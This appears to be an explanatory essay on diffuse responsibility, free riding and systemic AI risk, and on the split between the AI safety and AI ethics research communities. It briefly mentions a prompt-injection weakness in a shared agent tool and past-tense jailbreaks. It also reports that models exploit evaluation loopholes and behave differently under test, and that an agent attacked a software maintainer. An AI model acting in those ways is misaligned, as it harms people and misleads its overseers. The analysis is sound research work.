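# Coordination and Diffuse Responsibility in AI Safety: Why Shared Risks Are Hard to Act On

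## What coordination and responsibility mean in AI safety work

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes research on how the systems behave, tests before and after release, and the laws and standards that govern their use. This work is shared among companies that build AI models, companies that put the models into products, outside testers, government agencies and universities, most of which do not answer to one another. Coordination means aligning their decisions to reach a result that none could reach alone. Responsibility concerns who has a duty to prevent a harm and who must answer for it afterwards. Both become difficult when many organisations contribute to the same risk.

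### An example with five companies

Suppose five competing companies sell AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. All of the agents contain the same open-source tool, which lets them open web pages and run commands. The tool has a weakness that lets the author of a malicious web page slip commands to any agent that reads the page. Each company knows about the weakness and has engineers who could deal with it, but no law or contract requires any of them to.

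Suppose first that the only remedy is to switch off the function that lets agents run commands without being asked. Customers like the function, so a company that switches it off alone loses business to the other four. It also gains little safety, because an attack through any rival's agents would frighten customers away from the whole industry. If all five switch it off, the danger ends and no company loses business to the others. Each company would prefer that to keeping both the function and the danger, so each is willing to switch it off if the others do.

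Suppose instead that an engineer can repair the tool itself in two weeks. The code is public, so one company's repair protects everyone who installs the update. All five companies want the repair, but each has a reason to wait because it expects one of the other four to do the work.

Learning what the others are doing has opposite effects in the two cases. A company that hears its rivals are switching off the function has good reason to do the same, but if it hears that a rival has started on the repair, it has good reason to stop its own work on it. The companies therefore need assurance that the others will also give up the function, such as a promise they can check or a rule that binds all five. For the repair, they need somebody to pick one of them to do it. A joint statement that the weakness matters could help with the function but not the repair, because each company might take it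 as a sign that another was already at work.

### Public goods, free riding and equilibrium

Economists would call the repair a public good. Economics Online's *The Free Rider Problem* gives two defining properties: nobody can restrict the good's use once it exists, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A free rider enjoys such a good and lets other people pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the usual reasoning. If the others produce the good, I will have it without paying. If they do not, my contribution alone will not produce it. Either way, I do better to keep my money. According to the same entry, a free rider problem can also exist without any free riders. If all five companies wait, none of them is a free rider, because there is no repair to enjoy.

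Contributing to a public good can mean providing resources, like the engineer's two weeks, or showing restraint, like giving up the function. Both can invite free riding. A company might prefer to keep the function even after its rivals had given it up, and then they would have little reason to trust its promise to give it up if they did. The example assumes that none of the five companies has this preference. Whether real AI developers have it is an empirical question.

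The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "coordination problem" only for cases in which people fail to coordinate just because they lack information, as when two people agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. It uses "collective action problem" for cases in which interests conflict. In a wider sense, a coordination problem is any situation in which parties would do better by acting together, but each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. This wider sense covers the companies that would switch off the function if their rivals did.

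A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The function creates two such equilibria. In the first, all five companies keep the function, and a company that drops it alone loses customers. In the second, all five have dropped it, and a company that restores it alone brings back the danger. All five prefer the second, but both are stable, so stability doesn't show that the parties like their situation.

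Whether anyone makes the repair depends on how its cost compares with each company's expected losses. Suppose the repair costs 20,000 dollars and the weakness costs each of the five companies 10,000 dollars in expected losses. Together they would save 50,000 by spending 20,000, but a company that pays alone ends up 10,000 worse off, so nobody pays. If the expected loss is 50,000 each, a company that pays alone still gains 30,000. There are then five equilibria in which one company makes the repair and the other four wait, and these figures don't determine which company it should be. The standard free rider's reasoning fails here because one contribution is enough and is worth making, but the companies may still lose months waiting for one another.

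Coordination also gets harder as more people are involved. David Hume pointed out in his *Treatise* of 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project ends if he fails to do his part. With a thousand owners, he wrote, "each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Five companies are closer to the two neighbours, while the users of a popular tool are closer to the thousand owners.

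### Accident, misuse and systemic risk

If an attack did come through the tool, most people would look for the attacker or the faulty code. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this as the prevailing habit in the field. Analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. It assumes that, in many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same even if one party changed its behaviour.

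Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure, which better sensors would not have removed, to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

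"Systemic risk" is a related term from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market (*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025). Applied to AI, it means the risk of harm from interactions among many AI systems, organisations and institutions, rather than from one faulty product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that such harm can occur even when every system works exactly as its designers intended. A simple example is what *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls a monoculture, in which critical services all adopt the same model and so share its faults.

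The meaning of "systemic risks" varies, however. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are the effects of AI on jobs and on human autonomy. It treats dependence on a few shared models separately, as a problem of institutions and coordination.

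All three categories apply to the shared tool. An attacker who plants a malicious page is misusing it, and an agent that runs a stray command by mistake causes an accident. It is a systemic problem that the weakness remains after five companies have learned of it. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption holds for only one of the two remedies. The risk hardly changes if a single company gives up the function, but it disappears if a single company repairs the tool. Anyone who looked only for risks that no single party could remove would overlook the repair, which none of the five companies has made even though any of them could.

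Calling a risk structural can also seem to excuse people. In the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. The Uber case doesn't support that inference. The engineers worked under pressure, but they still made a decision they could be held accountable for.

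### Kinds of responsibility

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same crash in Tempe, Arizona, using terms that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if they were a cause of it. Moral responsibility concerns whether they deserve blame or praise. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that they must pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position.

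An actor can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A volunteer who wrote the faulty line in the shared tool is a cause of a later attack but may deserve no blame for an honest mistake. The law can hold a party liable for what another did, even if that party contributed nothing to the harm. Ryan and colleagues also say that an actor can be responsible for omissions, which matters here because the five companies' fault, if they have one, is something they did not do. Ryan and colleagues propose a method in which an analyst goes through the roles around a system and looks for duties that are unassigned, duplicated or never communicated. An analyst using it here would quickly find that the repair was assigned to no one.

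The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) contrasts blame for past harm with forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what a party should do to remedy a harm or prevent the next one. Philosophers disagree about who should carry this forward-looking duty. The volunteer must repair the tool if the duty goes to whoever caused the problem, but the companies must do so if it goes to whoever is most capable of preventing the harm.

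The two directions are connected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats forward-looking responsibility as an obligation, grounded in a party's role, to guard against the harms that its activities impose on others. It makes blame after the event depend on that duty, so if nobody held the duty beforehand, there is little ground for blame later. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) grades legal fault by what a party intended, knew or should have known, from purpose, the most serious, through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. By that measure, knowledge counts against all five companies, but because they all knew equally, it cannot show which of them should have done the repair. It seems safe to say only that each company owed its own customers some protection, since it sold them the agents, but none had a clear duty to repair the tool for everybody.

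Accountability is a separate concept, which Mark Bovens (2007) defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can persuade a parliament to do so. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, because published information is not necessarily scrutinised by any particular forum. One of the five companies could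 therefore publish a full description of the weakness without having to answer to anyone.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use this definition to describe two ways in which accountability for AI breaks down. It may spread over so many actors that none is answerable, a version of the "problem of many hands", or it may fall on something that cannot bear it, such as the AI system itself. They identified 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one documented incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person operating it. They chose OpenClaw because they expected it to illustrate their framework, so the count is weak evidence of how common such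 conditions are.

### The parties and what moves them

Unlike the five companies in the example, the organisations that share responsibility for real AI systems do different jobs. They also differ in what they know, what they can change and what they gain by acting.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What brings it money or standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who build models | Training data, internal test results, safety problems met on the way | The model, its safeguards, the date of release | Sales of access to models; investment |
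| Deployers, who put models to use | How customers use a product and where it fails | Permissions, settings, human checks | Sales, or savings in their own work |
| Evaluators, who test models | What their tests show, within the access they have | Test methods and the findings they report | Fees, grants or public budgets; in some cases fees from the developer under test |
| Regulators | What companies report and what the law lets them demand | Rules, investigations, penalties | Public budgets and a legal mandate |
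| Standards bodies | Accepted practice across an industry | The text of standards, which are mostly voluntary | Membership fees, sales of standards |
| Academic researchers | Methods and independent findings; little about unreleased models | Their own choice of questions | Salaries, grants, publications |
| Users | The harm they meet in daily use | Their own use, and whether they report a problem | Nothing for safety work; they are the ones who pay |

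Developers depend on suppliers of data and computing power. All the organisations that contribute to a finished AI service make up the AI supply chain.

Developers hold most of the knowledge in that chain. Bengio and colleagues report that developers often do not disclose what data they used, what safety problems arose during development or how their models performed in internal tests, and that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can see. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, including security, but it leaves regulators and researchers judging risks from partial evidence. Deployers see failures in daily use but may have no routine for reporting them to developers.

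A company also has less reason to pay for preventing harm that falls on outsiders, appears late or is hard to trace, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, proposes dividing duties according to each party's actual control, information and capacity to respond. For instance, businesses that use AI would report operational risks to developers, and evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest. This is a sensible way to decide who should act, but the accompanying list of tasks does not specify who would pay for them, so a party could formally accept its duty and still have the same financial reasons to delay. The same work assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had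 relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### Working side by side and working together

A different academic field also studies each party's conduct, and fields can combine in two ways. In multidisciplinary work, several fields study the same problem, each with its own questions and methods. In interdisciplinary work, they integrate their concepts or methods into something new to all of them.

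Research on free riding is largely of the first kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven disciplines interested in it. Social psychologists ask how inclined people are to free ride, game theorists ask when self-interest recommends it, and moral philosophers ask when it is wrong. The disciplines are not completely separate, since economists use the first two groups' answers to look for efficient ways to pay for public goods. Ryan and colleagues, four of them from a computer science department and one from a law school, offer an example of the second kind. They combined Hart's categories of responsibility with an engineering notation for tasks and resources to produce a method for finding a missing duty before anyone is hurt. A lawyer working alone would more likely have found the missing duty after the accident, and an engineer might have recorded it as a technical fault.

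## Why systemic AI risk needs several disciplines, and needs them continuously

A systemic risk usually passes through technical, organisational, economic and legal links before it hurts anyone. In the Uber crash, the disabled brake was the technical link, and the pressures on the engineers were the organisational and economic ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a legal link, because governments usually relieve such pressure through regulation and liability. A different field studies each link, so experts in one field can examine the case and find nothing wrong, or propose a remedy that fails or moves the harm elsewhere because of a link they don't study.

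*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the harms that AI could do to whole societies, includes a fictional story in which this happens. Scientists release a free algorithm that uses public and purchasable data to answer questions about a person. Employers use it to check whether applicants are likely to be arrested within a year, and they turn down innocent people who resemble past offenders. Some of those people then steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which leads them to suspect the unemployed, and news of the arrests goes back into its data. Regulators and courts try to stop this on privacy grounds but struggle, because anyone may use the information.

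A machine learning researcher who checked the algorithm's predictions would find that many came true, because the predictions help cause the arrests. An employer's lawyer would find that the firm had used only lawful data. A labour economist could measure the unemployment and a criminologist the thefts without either tracing both to the same software. Retraining the algorithm on newer data, a common fix for stale predictions, would make matters worse, because that data would include the arrests the algorithm had caused. The story is invented, but Critch and Russell take one step in it, the effect of unemployment on crime, from published research.

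### How systemic harm builds up

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective covers influence in two directions. Existing pressures can make an AI system more dangerous, as they did at Uber, and AI can also change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's submarines and missiles, the threatened state might escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the study of AI risk, because many of them study how wars or segregation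 can arise without anyone intending them. They complained that, outside economics, few had taken an interest.

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability. Their decision tree, modelled on safety engineers' fault trees, first separates harms by whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If no such group exists, the harm is Type 1, which they call "diffusion of responsibility". Here the phrase means that no creator is uniquely accountable, and it does not refer to the psychological effect of the same name. The other five types concern what a unified creator expected or intended. The technology may have a bigger effect than its creator expected, or a worse one. The creator may knowingly allow harmful side effects, or may be a criminal group or a state that builds the technology to do harm.

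The paper's real example of Type 1 is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. In a longer fictional example, the "production web", companies automate their management and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, which respond faster. Companies that keep human managers cannot match their prices. Eventually mines, builders, hauliers and factories supply one another without any human input, and none of them has a commercial reason to protect people.

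The tree shows who built a technology but little about how many people contributed to the harm by using it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that TASRA does not cover whether, or how many, humans take part in causing a catastrophe. A harm with one identifiable creator and thousands of careless deployers would fall outside Type 1.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output and payment for labour about 60%, so companies depend on people as customers and workers. If AI took over most work, people could still vote and shop, but institutions would no longer depend on them and might gradually stop serving them. This could happen even if every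 AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

Remedies can move the problem from one institution to another. For example, a government could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people economically, but it would make them dependent on a government that has less reason to listen to them because it relies less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the problem calls for economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and other fields, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work beyond the model itself, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

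Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario itself uses social science superficially. It includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps before it is very capable, and thinks these conflicts could slow the process, reverse it or cause disruption of their own. The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protest mainly as checks that AI would weaken. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, since he offers his historical analogies only as illustrations.

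So far the evidence on gradual effects is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. By late 2025, researchers in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment, but others had found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. This pattern is consistent with either a temporary adjustment or the start of a larger change. Tests of what AI can do will not be enough to determine which it is, because the effect on jobs also depends on how fast firms adopt AI and whether demand grows when work becomes cheaper.

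### One shared model, seen by five fields

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI services to flag possible tumours on scans. They buy from a dozen vendors, but every vendor builds on the same general-purpose model. Each year the model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault, such as missing a whole class of tumours after an update. Each hospital can expect one such fault in a century, just as it would if it had its own model with the same 1% chance. But the shared model creates a 1% chance every year that all 100 hospitals are affected at once, whereas with separate models and independent faults, the chance of even ten being affected in the same year would be less than one in ten million.

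Machine learning researchers can test the model for the fault, but their results will be the same whether one hospital uses it or all of them do, so the tests cannot show how far the damage would spread. Test scores also don't reliably predict how a model will perform in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

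Security specialists would notice at once that the hospitals share a model, because an attack that works on it could work at every hospital. They might still advise hospitals to stay with the developer with the best defences, which would make a successful attack less likely but more damaging.

Economists can explain why the hospitals ended up with a single model. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and each vendor picks the best or cheapest of the few. The added danger of a common failure falls on patients everywhere rather than on the vendors. An economist might therefore propose a subsidy for hospitals that use a second model. But if the two developers trained their models on similar data, both may miss the same tumours, and only a technical test can show whether they do.

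If the model fails, the hospitals will have to rely on their doctors. Researchers who study behaviour in organisations have found that doctors can become a weaker safeguard as they use AI. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. A researcher studying one hospital could find both effects without learning that 99 other hospitals depended on the same model.

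Lawyers would ask who has to pay for a missed tumour. This is often unclear, partly because nobody can reliably trace how a model arrived at an output. A legislature could settle this by requiring a doctor to sign off every scan. Patients would then have somebody to sue, but the duty would rest on a person who may be getting worse at catching the model's mistakes. If the law also released the developer from liability, the company best placed to correct the fault would have less reason to look for it.

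A sensible remedy would combine these findings. The hospitals could add a second model once testers had shown that it makes different mistakes, doctors could regularly read scans unaided, and the developer could remain liable for faults it should have found. Using different models protects against a shared fault, but the models could still interact harmfully. The trading firms in the flash crash used a variety of algorithms, and the damage came from the way those algorithms reacted to one another.

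### Explainable AI as a precedent

Engineers have often built safety devices on mistaken assumptions about the people who would depend on them. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger give two examples in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023). Designers fitted seat belts and crash-test dummies to the average male body, and women died in cars at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were inaccurate on darker skin and missed dangerously low levels in some patients during the COVID pandemic. Vallor and Luger direct an interdisciplinary research programme, so they have an interest in promoting such work. But AI research has a similar case, supported by experimental evidence.

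Explainable AI research tries to show people why a model gave an answer, for instance by highlighting the words in a text that most influenced the answer. Many researchers assumed that seeing these reasons would help people judge when to trust the model. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, since people who received recommendations with explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone.

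Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the models in those experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on deceptive reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. People would have matched the model's score by always agreeing with it, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them agree more often, without improving their judgement.

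To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission questions that required logical reasoning. Some participants saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation from either the model or a human expert. Some explanations covered only the recommended answer, while others also covered the next most likely answer.

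On all three tasks, people and the model together did better than either did alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy often rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. Average accuracy can hide this change. If a model is right four times in five, for example, a two-point gain on its right answers and an eight-point loss on its wrong ones leave the average unchanged. Yet people have become worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is the main reason for having them check it. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer only when the model's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

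The participants were crowd workers doing tasks that needed little training, so doctors or judges might react differently. Explanations also have other uses, such as helping developers find faults. Still, a law requiring an explanation with every recommendation could lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. Its drafters could not learn this by examining the model, so somebody has to run the experiment on the people who will use it.

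### Why one consultation is not enough

Advice that a developer gets from a psychologist, an economist and a lawyer before release would soon go out of date, because models, users and rules keep changing. The doctors in the clinical study were worse at reading scans unaided a few months after they started using AI, so an assessment at the start would have overstated how well they could later manage without it. Safety tests also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test that worked on one generation of models may give misleading results on the next.

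The changes also affect one another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which AI systems learn from data that people produce, people adjust to the systems, and their new behaviour becomes data for later systems. Companies, users and regulators adapt to one another in the same way. Even simple programs can change how a group behaves. In one experiment, a few bots that acted at random made it easier for people to coordinate. Han and colleagues argue that models of purely human behaviour are no longer enough. They list the link between short experiments and long-term change as an open problem, which limits what we can conclude from a single study.

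AI capabilities also change faster than the institutions meant to respond to them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew during 2025 from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Over roughly the first half of that year, the share of US workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46%. Bansal and colleagues released their paper in June 2020 and presented it at a conference 11 months later. With the same delay, a study of early 2025's coding agents would have been presented when newer agents could handle tasks about three times as long.

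Standards and laws take longer still. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's requirements. Even the review by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026 to keep governments up to date, used evidence published before December 2025, which was at least ten months old by October 2026.

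Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. A standing group of researchers from several fields would not remove the dilemma, but it would make early action less risky because the group could notice when a rule was failing and propose a change. Some evidence is useful only if researchers keep collecting it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the complexity of new laws and the proportion of widely read or watched material that people still create. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous, so a single measurement would be of little use, but measurements over several years could show how fast human influence was declining and whether a remedy had slowed it.

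### When engineers are enough

Many safety problems are ordinary engineering problems, and involving other fields would waste effort. An engineer can fix the shared web-browsing tool in two weeks without consulting an economist. Users can sometimes get around a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense, and machine learning researchers are the right people to fix that. No one can yet give a firm numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and more research in sociology would not provide one.

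Involving several disciplines also takes time, because specialists have to learn one another's terms and methods. This may further slow an institution that is already too slow. Bengio and colleagues themselves narrowed their 2026 review to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement the work of other bodies that study these subjects.

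The objection holds when a remedy works the same way however people respond to it, as a corrected line of code does once users have installed it. It does not hold for explanations, human checks or subsidies for a second model, because their effect depends on what doctors, vendors and competitors do next. Even for these remedies, the work need not involve a large committee. Bansal and seven colleagues tested an assumption about users that other researchers had built methods on. In the hospital example, engineers could correct the fault in the model alone, but someone would still have to check every year that the doctors could read a scan without the model.

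## How the research communities work apart

Two communities do much of the research on harm from AI. AI safety research focuses on keeping control of AI systems and preventing severe harm, while AI ethics research focuses on fairness, accountability and harm that is already happening. If both studied the tumour-detection model that the 100 hospitals share, safety researchers would probably look for scans that make it fail and try to find out why. Ethics researchers would ask which patients' tumours it misses and what those patients can do about it. The hospitals need both answers, but the two groups seldom work together.

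AI safety and AI ethics research have different origins, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety research began with philosophical work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI more intelligent than people could escape human control. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward without doing the task. Ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. It grew quickly once AI systems in everyday use had caused visible harm.

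### How far apart they are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They labeled papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They gave each author one of the same three labels, based on all of that author's papers together.

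Roytburg and Miller linked every two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same group, a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. To test whether chance could explain this, they compared the real network with partly randomised versions, called null models. One null model kept the links and shuffled the group labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom they were linked to. Fewer than 1% of the random networks reached the real figure.

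The labels make this result hard to interpret. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 were labeled purely safety, 1,003 purely ethics and 2,328, or 51%, mixed. Some of the mixed authors may do little work across the two fields, because a single keyword is enough to change a label and the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing". Still, with half its authors mixed, the network doesn't look like two closed camps.

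The percentages are also consistent only if every author counted belongs to one of two groups, with no mixed group. Homophily was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Both can be lower than the overall 83.1% because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the groups, these percentages imply 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a group. But Roytburg and Miller can't have got this result by dropping the mixed authors. That would have left no links between the groups to count, because a paper written together by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would have changed at least one of their labels.

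Presumably they assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards, although they don't describe this step. If so, the figure shows only that four in five collaborations are between people who lean the same way. It does not support their statement that these people work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The method also creates some of the similarity, because two co-authors share at least one paper and that paper helps determine both their labels. Shuffling the labels removes this connection, so the comparison with chance probably exaggerates the separation.

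Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most links, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, regardless of field. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were linked within five steps, which suggests that ethics research consists of many small groups rather than one closed community.

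### Whether they answer each other

Researchers who never write together may still read and discuss each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest from safety laboratories, individual safety researchers and an earlier collection. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it integrated the two fields' ideas. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four ways of dealing with the other field.

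| Mode | How researchers treat the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | They leave its positions aside | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | They put its concerns beside their own without discussing its positions | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | They discuss its positions and look for shared problems or methods | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
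| Radical confrontation | They reject its assumptions or its legitimacy | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Low scores don't show that researchers deliberately refused to engage, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. Someone writing about how to protect a model from corrupted data may have no reason to mention fairness. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model's scores was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, a simpler count also suggests that the fields engage little with each other: about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

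The two fields meet most directly over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged ones. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group address whether many AI systems can be dangerous together when each is safe alone. That is the central question about systemic risk, and it can easily go unanswered if researchers in each field think it belongs to the other.

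### What they disagree about

Ethics researchers object that existential risk is a distraction. As Roytburg and Miller summarise the argument, talent, money and attention are limited, and devoting them to unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. Justice for these people is then delayed until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers. Some ethics papers add that fears of losing control assume abilities that AI systems often lack. One of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite for this is from 2022, and the claim needs rechecking for each new generation of systems.

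The distraction argument depends on whether both kinds of research draw on the same resources. They certainly compete for governments' attention. It is less clear that they compete for money, because a donor who pays for research on human extinction might not otherwise have paid for research on fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the influence of funding an open question. Some work serves both sides. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be an existential risk, but it would come about through ordinary decisions on jobs, taxes and the media.

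Critics of ethics research reply that its demands are too vague to implement, because engineers who hear that a model should be just or inclusive still don't know what to change in its training. This is sometimes true, but ethics researchers have produced datasheets, which are standard forms that record how a dataset was made, and numerical measures of fairness. Safety research has a similar gap. One technical researcher, whom Bo and colleagues interviewed for the 2026 survey discussed below, said that the hard part was defining a bad output and that their own work assumed somebody had already done so. A demand may also be vague because people disagree about values, in which case an exact specification would hide the disagreement without settling it.

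Open hostility is rare in print. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, but only 26 do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study social media or online forums, where the tone may differ.

### Why the separation lasts

The two fields accept different kinds of evidence. Safety researchers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, or attack a model to see how it fails. Ethics researchers more often audit systems in use and interview the people affected. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers and 26 were sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions that use it. The rest worked on governance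 or on philosophical and moral questions.

Participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. When a risk was serious and current, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks. The estimated preference was 0.32 points smaller for technical researchers, who also collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. Yet the groups largely agreed on how severe the four risks were, which suggests that they disagree more about how to study them.

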